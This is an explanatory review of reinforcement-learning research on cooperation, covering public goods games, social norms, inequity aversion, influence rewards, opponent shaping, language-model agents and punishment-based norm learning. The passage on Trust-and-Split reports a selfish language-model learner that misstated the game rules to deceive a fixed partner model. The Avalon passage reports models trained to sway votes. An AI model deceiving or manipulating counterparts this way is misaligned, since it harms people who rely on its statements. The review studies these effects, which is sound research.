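# Reinforcement learning for cooperation: learned social norms and influence on human behaviour

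## Social dilemmas, norms and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, or agent, by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. Researchers studying cooperation have trained agents to learn a group's norms, and have also trained agents to change what people do, for example by playing alongside them, altering who meets whom in a social network, or deciding how a group shares out its money. Some studies use only simulations of artificial agents, while others start from records of human play and end with a test on paid participants.

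Cooperation needs promoting because groups often face social dilemmas, in which each member gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI methods for designing social and economic rules, gives the example of a fish stock that renews itself at a fixed rate. Every boat gains from a larger catch, but if every boat takes one, the stock collapses.

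### The public goods game

Experimenters often reduce the problem to a game with coins. Four players receive 10 coins each. Each player decides how many to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used this multiplier and group size with human players.

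A coin in the fund grows to 1.6 coins, but the player who put it there gets back only a quarter of that, 0.4. The contributor is 0.6 coins poorer and the other three are 1.2 coins richer between them. A player's earnings for the round are therefore

earnings = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × (sum of all four contributions).

If players either give everything or keep everything, the whole game fits in a small table.

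| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings from contributing all 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Earnings from keeping all 10 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

Each player ends with 16 coins if all four contribute and 10 if none do. If only one free rides, that player ends with 22 and the three contributors with 12 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 6 more coins by keeping their coins than by contributing them. A player who cares only about this round's earnings therefore keeps them, and if all four do so, each ends with 6 fewer coins than if all had contributed.

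The dilemma does not depend on these particular numbers. With a multiplier M and N players, a contributed coin returns M/N to its owner, and Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, put the condition for a dilemma at M below N. (M also has to be above 1, or the group would gain nothing from the fund.)

People cooperate more than the table alone would suggest. Alsobay and colleagues ran the game in 360 versions with 7,100 human participants. In versions without punishment, players contributed an average of 73% of the coins they had on hand, although a contributed coin never returned more than 0.7 coins to its owner. That average covers very different games, including some that let players chat and some that placed everyone's coins in the fund at the start and let players take them out. In the games that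 Koster and colleagues ran with an equal split, contributions fell over ten rounds. So people do cooperate, but their cooperation is fragile, and both facts matter for simulating it.

### Learning the game by reward

*Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a learner that is not told what to do and has to find out which actions earn reward by trying them. Suppose that such an agent is one of the four players. Its state is the situation it faces at the start of a round, such as what each player contributed in the previous round. Its action is the number of coins it contributes, and its reward is what it earns in the round. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. Two examples are "contribute 10 if everyone did so last time, otherwise nothing" and "always keep everything".

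At first the agent chooses more or less at random. It records what followed each choice, shifts its policy towards the choices that earned more, and occasionally tries the others in case its estimates are wrong. If three scripted players always contribute, the agent will soon learn that keeping its coins earns 22 and contributing them earns 16, and it will become a free rider.

That result depends on the agent's having nothing to fear from the next round. RL agents maximise a return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, and usually a discounted one:

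G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. In a second version of the game, which has no fixed end, the three scripted players are replaced by three who contribute until someone defects and then never contribute again. An agent that always contributes earns 16 in every round, for a return of 16/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns 22 once and 10 in every later round, for a return of 22 + 10γ/(1 − γ). The two returns are equal at γ = 0.5. With γ at 0.9, cooperation is worth 160 and defection 112; with γ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 23 and defection about 26. The same learning procedure therefore produces a cooperator or a free rider, depending on γ and the other players' policies.

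Those other policies become a problem when learners replace the scripted players. In *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Herrmann and Abel define multi-agent RL as the search for optimal policies for two or more agents in a shared environment. Each agent is part of the others' environment. Suppose four untrained agents each toss a coin to decide whether to contribute. On average, 1.5 of the other three contribute, so an agent earns 16 by keeping its coins and 10 by contributing. Each agent learns this and starts to keep its coins. Once all four do so, keeping earns 10 instead of the 16 each had learned to expect, because the others have learned the same thing.

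This problem is called non-stationarity. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues surveyed proposed remedies in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still counts it among the main obstacles to cooperation between independent learners. The same paper lists a second obstacle, credit assignment, which means working out whose action produced a reward. In the coin game, an agent's own choice changes its earnings by 6 coins, while the other three agents' choices change them by up to 12. An agent may therefore contribute in a good round, keep its coins in a bad one, and learn exactly the wrong lesson about the effect of its choice.

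Even cooperation that agents have already learned can break down in this way. If every agent contributes because defecting would bring retaliation, nobody defects, so retaliation never occurs and no reward keeps it in the agents' policies. If the agents then lose the tendency to retaliate, free riding again yields a reward of 22.

### Conventions and norms

Some failures to cooperate involve no temptation to defect. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and crash if they choose differently. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses payoffs from the philosopher David Lewis, in which each player scores 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This is a coordination problem, in which neither player gains by abandoning a shared choice and the only difficulty is settling on one of the two solutions.

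A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because others do, although other patterns would also work. Lewis's 1969 definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, is stricter. It requires that everyone conforms and expects everyone else to, that everyone prefers general conformity provided that the others conform, that some other pattern would have served if people had happened to adopt it, and that all of this is common knowledge. The arbitrariness is essential, so people cannot learn, for example, which side others drive on by inspecting the road.

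A convention can also suit some members of a group better than others, even when the group coordinates on it perfectly. When a phone call drops, for example, one caller has to ring back and pay for the call while the other waits. Each would rather the other rang, but both prefer either arrangement to a busy signal. Lewis's account covers this case too.

Contributing to the common fund is not a convention in this sense, because a player who expects everyone else to contribute can pocket 22 coins by not contributing, whereas a driver who expects everyone else to keep right has reason enough to do the same. To sustain a pattern like contributing, a group needs something more, often a social norm, which is a pattern of behaviour that the group upholds through shared expectations and by approving or punishing conduct. A sanction is a penalty imposed on someone for conduct that others disapprove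 of. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes informal sanctions that range from gossip to ostracism.

Bicchieri's main claim is that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination problem, and the coin game can show how. Let each player spend a coin, after seeing the contributions, to take 3 coins from somebody else. Three contributors who each fine a lone free rider once cut the free rider's 22 coins to 13, which is less than the 16 that contributing would have earned. Where the others contribute and punish, it now pays to contribute. Where the others do neither, a lone contributor still ends with 4 coins and would do better to keep the 10. There are now two stable patterns instead of one, and which of them a player should follow depends on what the player expects of the rest, just as it does on the road. (In Bicchieri's own version the expectations of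 others can do the work without a fine, because people who recognise those expectations as legitimate come to prefer conforming.)

Sanctions are expensive, though. In the round just described, the free rider loses 9 coins and the punishers spend 3, so the group destroys 12 coins to discipline one member. Full cooperation earns the group 6 coins more per round than cooperation with one free rider, so the group recovers its loss once the free rider has cooperated for two rounds. Punishment is also a social dilemma itself, because a contributor who leaves it to the other two keeps 12 coins instead of 11. One proposed answer is a further norm that obliges people to punish, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that somebody then has to enforce that norm too.

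Experiments by Alsobay and colleagues support the worry about cost. Allowing punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80%, but average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns when nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns when everybody does. In one cluster of game settings, punishment raised earnings from 0.56 to 0.80, while in another it cut them from 0.78 to 0.44. Whether players could talk to one another was the best single predictor of whether punishment raised or lowered earnings. An agent trained with the level of contributions as its reward could therefore look successful while leaving its group poorer.

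Conventions and norms are harder to separate in practice than by definition. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one frustrates everybody's preferences, including their own, and invites reproach. Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, replied that a tendency is not enough, because a group could maintain a convention without anyone thinking that people *ought* to follow it. People also often follow norms when nobody can catch them, which is hard to explain if they are only weighing fines against gains. An RL agent that has encountered a norm only through fines is doing just that, so its compliance may look like a person's but disappear when the fines stop.

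Norms can also persist despite the harm they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites norms that discriminate against women and minorities. An agent that learns to uphold whatever norms a group upholds will learn these too.

### Where an agent can intervene

A learning agent could make a difference in the coin game in four ways. It can adopt the group's norms, which means learning how much the others expect it to contribute and what they punish. It can act as a partner, playing so that the people it plays with contribute more. It can decide which players share a fund. Or it can replace the equal split with some other rule. An agent that works on links, payments or allocations without playing is a social planner. Tacchetti and colleagues review work on all four, but they include AI systems with simple or fixed policies alongside those trained by RL, and this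 difference affects what the results show about learning.

Judging such an agent requires at least two measures, surplus and inequality. The surplus is the total number of coins the players take home over all rounds. A round yields 64 coins if everybody contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount towards 1 when one person has everything. In the coin game it is 0 both when everybody contributes fully and when nobody does, so equality alone does not show that the agent succeeded. Koster and colleagues gave some groups unequal starting coins, 10 for one player and 2 for each of the others, which is a Gini coefficient of 0.38.

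A question throughout the field is whether an agent needs human data. The alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or other learning agents, without people. Self-play has a clear weakness for conventions. Two agents that learn to drive together will settle on the left or the right by chance and score perfectly, but they are as likely as not to have chosen the opposite side from human drivers. For social dilemmas the case is less clear. Simulated players that maximise their own earnings should be an adequate substitute for human data if people learn to do the same, but they will give misleading results if people bring habits, a sense of fairness and expectations of one another. The evidence from 2022 leans towards human data, since participants in a study by Koster and colleagues preferred a redistribution rule trained on imitations of people to one trained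 on earnings-maximisers, though not when everyone started with equal coins. Three years later Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, wrote only that modelling human behaviour "may" be necessary.

Researchers usually bring in human data through behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict and reproduce people's recorded actions. The model can then stand in for a person in a simulated game. However, it copies only behaviour, and a norm is more than behaviour. As Bicchieri points out, when a norm forbids an action, we rarely see anyone take it, and we cannot tell from the record alone whether people do not take it because it is forbidden or because they have no interest in it.

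Success in simulation may not carry over to people. Koster and colleagues trained their agent with virtual players because training it live with people would have taken too much money and time, a constraint that most work in this area shares. But an agent trained this way learns to influence an imperfect model of people. A policy that raises contributions among virtual players may do so by exploiting a quirk that people don't share, and this can't be detected from its score in the simulation. Koster and colleagues therefore tested their finished rules on new groups of human players, who played for money and then voted.

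## How artificial agents learn to cooperate with one another

In the coin game a player cooperates or defects in a single move, but most real dilemmas take longer. A fishing crew that wants to spare the stock has to hold back trip after trip, deciding each time where to fish, how long to stay and what to do about crews that don't hold back. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore defined sequential social dilemmas, in which agents move about a simulated world for many steps, and cooperation and defection are properties of policies rather than single actions.

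The definition uses four payoffs from two-player games. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, 2R is larger than T + S (so that cooperating is better than taking turns exploiting each other), and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The rules of a simulated world don't specify these payoffs, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by training some policies in conditions that led to cooperation and others in conditions that led to defection, then pairing the policies and averaging their scores.

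Leibo and colleagues studied two games, with RL agents and no human players. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes a rival for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing in itself, but agents learned to do it when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more from a capture if both are near the prey. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which greed and fear both favour defection. Yet larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to differences in difficulty that a table of payoffs leaves out, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone.

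A high γ (the weight an agent gives to later rewards) favoured cooperation in the coin game, but in Gathering and Wolfpack agents with a higher γ defected more readily. In Gathering, attacking a rival takes time at first, but the attacker later has the apples to itself.

### Harvest and Clean Up

Two later games became the usual tests. The rules of one of them, Harvest, come from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Agents earn 1 for each apple they eat, and apples grow back faster near uneaten apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives exact regrowth rates for a five-player version, from which the average waiting times can be calculated.

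| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | never |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that strips an area has usually ruined it for good.

Suppose that five agents each maximise their own reward. At first they wander at random and leave most of the apples standing. Each then learns to head for the densest areas, where it can collect apples fastest, so those areas thin out and regrowth slows. Eventually an agent stands next to the last apple in an area. Eating it earns a reward of 1 immediately. Leaving it earns nothing unless the other four leave it too, and even then the new apples come much later and anyone may eat them. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, an apple 200 steps away is worth only about 0.13 of an apple now, so the agent eats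 the last one. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, a 2020 paper, isolates this choice in a variant where apples grow in separate patches and a patch never regrows once its last apple is eaten, however many apples are left elsewhere.

In 2017 simulations by Perolat and colleagues, agents harvesting a shared stock of apples got better at finding them for about 900 episodes, while the stock stayed healthy. Then the stock collapsed. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random, and by about the 500th step of an episode nothing was left to regrow. An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably, because all the losses from overharvesting fell on it.

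In Clean Up, apples grow in a field only if somebody clears waste from a river elsewhere on the map. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow, and new waste keeps arriving. Cleaning earns no reward, and the resulting apples go to whoever is in the field. An agent therefore earns less while cleaning than while collecting apples that grew because others cleaned. All five agents learn to wait in the field, so waste builds up in the river and no apples grow.

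Agents need to show restraint in Harvest and to work in Clean Up. To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate and others to free ride, then compared the two groups' rewards. Standard RL agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

Hughes and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of rewarding every agent with the group's total. Each agent would then receive reward for apples it had nothing to do with, and this problem grows with group size. A designer may also not have access to every agent's rewards, and agents trained this way adapt to the particular partners they trained with. Under Hughes and colleagues' own remedy, each agent remains mainly self-interested.

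### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues took a formula from two economists, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unequal gains. Agent i's reward becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind),

where rᵢ is what the agent earned and both averages run over all the other players, counting zero for anyone who is not ahead or not behind. Take two players who earn 4 and 10, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The poorer is 6 behind and ends with 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. The richer is 6 ahead and ends with 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. Hughes and colleagues liken the penalty for being behind to envy and the penalty for being ahead to guilt.

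In the coin game, guilt can protect cooperation that is already common, but it does little to start cooperation where it is rare. A lone free rider earns 22 and is 10 ahead of everyone else, so free riding is worth 22 − 10β, while contributing is worth 16. Contributing is therefore better if β is above 0.6. If only one of the other three contributes, a player who keeps their coins earns 14 and is ahead of only one person, so the guilt penalty shrinks to a third of its former size. Contributing earns 8 and leaves the player behind two free riders, which adds envy, so it is better only if β is above 1.8 + 2α.

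In Harvest and Clean Up, agents eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mostly produce noise. Hughes and colleagues gave each agent a running total of every player's apples, with older apples gradually counting for less, and applied the formula to these totals.

In the 2018 simulations by Hughes and colleagues, guilt worked well in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two took on most of the cleaning and the group's total reward rose sharply. Envy did not help. The reverse was true in Harvest, where a single envious agent among five made harvesting sustainable by fining agents that took too much. Each fine took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the fined agent's. The benefit vanished when the researchers delayed the penalties, which suggests that inequity aversion helps largely by attaching an immediate penalty to behaviour whose harm comes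 much later.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group has to share the trait. The fines that envious agents impose destroy a large part of the reward from the extra apples they save. Both kinds of agent also need to see what everybody else earns, which people and firms often cannot do.

### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did without the others' rewards. They paid an agent for changing what other agents do:

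reward = w₁ × (reward from the game) + w₂ × (influence on the others).

To measure agent k's influence on agent j, the program takes the probabilities of j's possible actions given what k actually did. It then works out what those probabilities would have been had k acted otherwise, and averages over k's alternatives, weighted by how likely k was to choose each. Influence is the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

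influence of k on j = D[ p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action) ].

The distance D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose that k is equally likely to move or stay still, and that j turns left with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. On average, j turns left half the time. If k moves, its influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If j turned left half the time whatever k did, k's influence would be zero.

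In simulation, groups of agents rewarded for influencing one another's actions collected more in both Clean Up and Harvest than standard agents did. They also did better than agents that could see one another's actions but earned nothing for influence. One agent in Clean Up learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their field of view. In another version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to estimate its influence, so training no longer needed access to the other agents' policies. The best scores also exceeded those that Hughes and colleagues had reported for both games.

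The formula doesn't require influence to benefit anyone, though. An agent could earn the influence reward by getting in another's way, and Jaques and colleagues concede that the result may depend on the game and on the balance between the two weights. They argue that influence through messages is safer because a listener that learns from its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. In their simulations, the agents that messages influenced most also tended to earn the most reward. But the argument holds only if the listener keeps learning and will meet the speaker again.

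### Learned tit-for-tat

An agent can also influence its partner by how it responds to defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. When cooperating or defecting takes many small actions, there is no single move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich addressed this problem in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018) by training two policies through self-play. The cooperative policy was trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the selfish policy on the agent's own reward.

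The agent starts with the cooperative policy. After each step it estimates how much its partner gained by the action it took, compared with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen:

debit = Q(partner's actual action) − Q(cooperative action).

Here Q is the total reward the partner can expect after an action if both players cooperate from then on. The agent adds up these debits, and if the sum passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperation.

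Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in Coins, a simulated two-player game. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. Average scores are used to compare the strategies.

| Strategy | Score against itself | Loss from facing a selfish partner | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of being selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
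| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Learned tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The loss is relative to a selfish agent's score against another selfish agent. Learned tit-for-tat was the only strategy that made the partner better off cooperating. A harsher strategy, which became permanently selfish as soon as its partner departed from the expected action, did no better than a selfish agent. It punished even harmless variations, whereas the debit counts only departures that benefit the partner.

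Lerer and Peysakhovich then fixed one player's policy and trained a selfish agent against it. Agents trained against a partner that always cooperated learned to exploit it, while those trained against tit-for-tat learned to cooperate.

The method is designed for two players. In a group of five, an agent that turned selfish would hurt the cooperators as well as the defector. The method also needs to know the partner's rewards to estimate what the partner gains. It defines cooperation as the highest joint score, which in a lopsided game could leave one player with almost everything. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a gradual version that roughly matches the partner's degree of cooperation instead of switching between two extremes.

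### Opponent shaping

Tit-for-tat changes what a partner learns, but as a by-product of a rule that designers worked out beforehand. Opponent shaping makes the partner's learning part of the agent's own calculation. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁, the numbers that fix its policy, to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the other agent's parameters θ₂ as given. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead raises

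V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the other agent's next learning step will make. That change depends on θ₁, because the other agent is learning from what the first one does. If defecting now will teach the partner to defect, the calculation includes the cost.

According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the simulated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners end up always defecting. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Some successors treat the whole learning process as one long game in which each update is a move. Piche and colleagues chose a version called Advantage Alignment, which needs only a small change to ordinary RL.

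An ordinary learner makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A₁ + bγ × A₂ × (discounted sum of the agent's own earlier advantages),

where A₁ and A₂ are the advantages of the current action for the agent and its partner, and b sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose that b and γ are both 1, and that an action costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 2. If things have recently gone well for the agent and its earlier advantages add up to 3, the action's weight is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and the agent learns to repeat it. If they add up to −3, the weight is −1 − 6 = −7, and the agent learns to avoid it. Returning good for good and harm for harm thus comes out of the arithmetic, without a separate rule for when to punish.

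Shaping does not always lead to cooperation, however. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies another version of shaping to language-model agents in simple repeated games. In some games the shaping agents led their opponents to outcomes that benefited only the shaper, and in others to outcomes that benefited both.

### Language-model agents

Large language models often cooperate before anyone trains them on a game, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to be helpful. Piche and colleagues tested whether the models still cooperate after RL. They trained several open models against copies of themselves in three simulated two-player dilemmas, with each copy maximising its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, presented with its name and move labels disguised, the models started out partly cooperative and gradually shifted to defection. The agents ended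 up greedy in all three games and in all the model families they tried.

In the game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. In each round, a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and neither knows at first who has the higher value. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If they tell the truth and the player who values the coins more takes them all, the pair earns 100 points a round, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for every coin, they split the coins and average 27.5 each. The agents trained on their own reward told the truth about their values and then asked for every coin.

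Piche and colleagues compared these greedy agents with two other kinds, one trained on the pair's summed reward and the other trained by Advantage Alignment. All three kinds started from Qwen 2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Pairing | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 each |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 each |
| Summed reward with greedy | 17.5 against 50.6 |
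| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 against 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 against 37.1 |

Agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards cooperate almost perfectly with one another, but a greedy partner takes most of their share. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment score somewhat lower with one another but lose far less to greedy partners. They also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators. Prompting a model without this training to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing things.

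The earlier experiment with a selfish learner and a fixed partner also had much the same result as before. Against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the learner began to win at Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules about whose coins were worth more, and the larger model sometimes accepted the false claim. Jaques and colleagues' argument about messages does not cover this case, because a fixed partner cannot learn to ignore a lie. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the learner found nothing to exploit and became cooperative.

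Opponent shaping carries over to language models, but not reliably. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training requires the other agent's advantages, though the finished agent does not need them. All the games had only two players, and the comparison did not include inequity aversion or a reward for influence.

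*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) is relevant to influence, although its games are not social dilemmas. In Avalon, players with hidden roles on opposing sides argue and vote. Language models trained by RL became particularly good at identifying other players' roles and predicting their actions. They also learned to sway votes when explicitly rewarded for doing so. Either side can use this ability, which supports Jaques and colleagues' caution against equating influence with cooperation.

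### Whether designers put the cooperation in by hand

The same objection applies to all these remedies. An RL agent learns to do whatever it is rewarded for, so if a designer adds a reward for cooperating and the agent then cooperates, the experiment has shown only that RL works.

Against some methods this is plainly right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-GCC*, placed small neural-network agents on a grid, where each plays public goods games with its neighbours. They multiplied the earnings of cooperators, and only cooperators, by

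1 + ρg(1 − g),

where g is the share of the population that cooperates and ρ is the size of the bonus. The bonus is largest when half the population cooperates and disappears when everyone does. Any rise in cooperation in the middle of that range is partly something the designer has bought. (If a cooperator's earnings are negative, as they can be when its neighbours defect, the same multiplier makes its loss worse.)

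Hughes and colleagues have a better defence against the charge that they built cooperation in. They studied which individual inclinations lead a group to cooperate, and took the ones they tested from research on people. Their formula has no terms for features of the games, such as rivers or apples, and the same inclination succeeded in one game and failed in the other, so the result was not simply built in. Jaques and colleagues go further and criticise earlier work for hand-crafting rewards to fit one environment. But both teams tried different settings and reported the ones that worked best, so the designers still had some influence on the results. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05, a hundredfold difference that would not have been guessed from the theory.

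Other studies do not change the agents' rewards. After the collapse in Perolat and colleagues' simulations, the agents learned to tag one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps, and the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. It recovered because some agents were always out of the game, which left fewer to eat, and not because the agents had learned restraint. In a related experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others from a territory and then harvested that territory sustainably. This is closer to enclosure than to cooperation. Inequality was also higher on maps where agents could shut others out.

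*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) uses a gentler intervention, in which simulated RL agents all observe the same arbitrary signal. The signal carries no information about the resource, but agents can learn to use it to take turns, much as Lewis's drivers could settle on either side of the road. The designer provides the signal and leaves the agents to find a convention.

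Opponent shaping changes how an agent learns but not its reward, so the objection that designers build the cooperation in has less force here. The designer still adds a term to the learning rule, and without that term every run by Piche and colleagues ended in greedy behaviour. Better evidence comes from selfish learners that have an unaltered reward and an ordinary learning rule, yet learn to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat or Advantage Alignment agent. They do so because the partner's behaviour makes cooperation more rewarding for them.

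Baumann (2022) used simulations to test whether agents keep cooperating after outside incentives are removed. He added a planning agent that rewards or penalises the players in simple games, choosing the amounts by anticipating their next learning step. Players who would otherwise have learned to defect learned to cooperate. After 4,000 episodes he switched the planner off, and the players continued learning for another 4,000. In some games they kept cooperating, as one would expect where neither player has a reason to abandon mutual cooperation. In others cooperation was unstable without the planner, although the incentives needed to maintain it shrank over time.

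## How norms form through punishment and reputation

In Baumann's simulations, an outside planner decided which actions to reward and which to penalise. Groups with social norms usually have no such planner. Their members punish one another, and a newcomer has to work out from these punishments what the group disapproves of.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built RL agents that learn in this way. Unlike agents with inequity aversion, these agents do not need to see what the others earn. They share only a public record of sanctions. Whenever one agent has another within range of a punishing beam, the record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing as approval.

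The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it for 50. If the agent is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps. Agents also have selfish reasons to fire, because a frozen rival cannot eat, so the recorded hits include both punishment and plain aggression.

### A classifier for disapproval

Each agent has its own classifier, a neural network separate from its policy network. From an image of the scene just before an agent has a chance to punish, the classifier estimates the probability p that the agent will fire. Training reduces the classifier's error, which is −ln(p) if the agent fired and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. An estimate of 0.8 produces an error of 0.22 if the agent fires and 1.61 if it doesn't. Agents pass up most chances to punish, so a classifier could do well by predicting that nobody ever fires. To prevent this, the training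 gives the two outcomes equal weight.

The classifier's verdict becomes an input to the policy, and it also determines a bonus:

bonus for firing = +α if p is at least 0.5, and −β if p is below 0.5.

An agent that doesn't fire receives neither the bonus (α) nor the penalty (β). Vinitsky and colleagues usually set β at twice α, so an agent that fired at random would break even only if the group disapproved of two-thirds of its targets. The agent learns by RL to maximise its reward from the game plus any bonuses, minus any penalties. It learns to enforce the norm because firing at the right targets earns the bonus, and to comply because complying helps it avoid being hit.

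The bonus also removes the temptation to leave punishment to others. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that people and agents are motivated to punish what their group punishes, so their simulations can show what such a group will come to punish but not why anyone punishes at all. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether humans who watch others punish some violations can extract a general rule and apply it to new ones.

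Compliance is also simpler in the agents than in people. The beam only penalises the offender, whereas a human reproach usually tells the offender what the group expects. That message seems to matter, since *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increased cooperation among people in a public goods game when it came with a signal about the norm.

### From chance hits to a norm

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agent in two simulated games that combine a social dilemma with a coordination problem. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries that grow at 384 sites, and they can replant any site in another colour. The more sites a colour has, the faster its berries grow, so a field of a single colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half of them get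 a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half have the same preference for green.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is probably a free rider.

The second game is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of waste. Clearing both kinds equally achieves nothing, so the agents have to do the work and also agree on which kind to clear.

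Suppose that early in training, when agents act mostly at random, they happen to fire at grey agents slightly more often than at red ones. The classifiers learn this difference, and firing at grey agents starts to earn the bonus. Agents then hit grey agents more often, which gives the classifiers clearer examples. An agent can now lower its risk by planting red berries. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

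They also trained groups with the same learning algorithm but without the classifier and bonus. They ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and the modified Clean Up 10 times. In these 2021 simulations, groups with the classifier coordinated better and collected more reward in both games. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. The reward totals include losses from punishment but exclude the bonus, so the improvement does not come from counting the bonus.

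Less punishment does not explain it either, because agents fired about as often as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up. However, they chose different targets. Grey agents and those that had planted the second most common colour now ran a higher risk of being punished than those that had planted the dominant colour.

### Norms that nobody prefers

This mechanism does not favour good norms over bad ones. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved. The group can then settle on a colour that no agent prefers, which happened repeatedly in the simulations by Vinitsky and colleagues.

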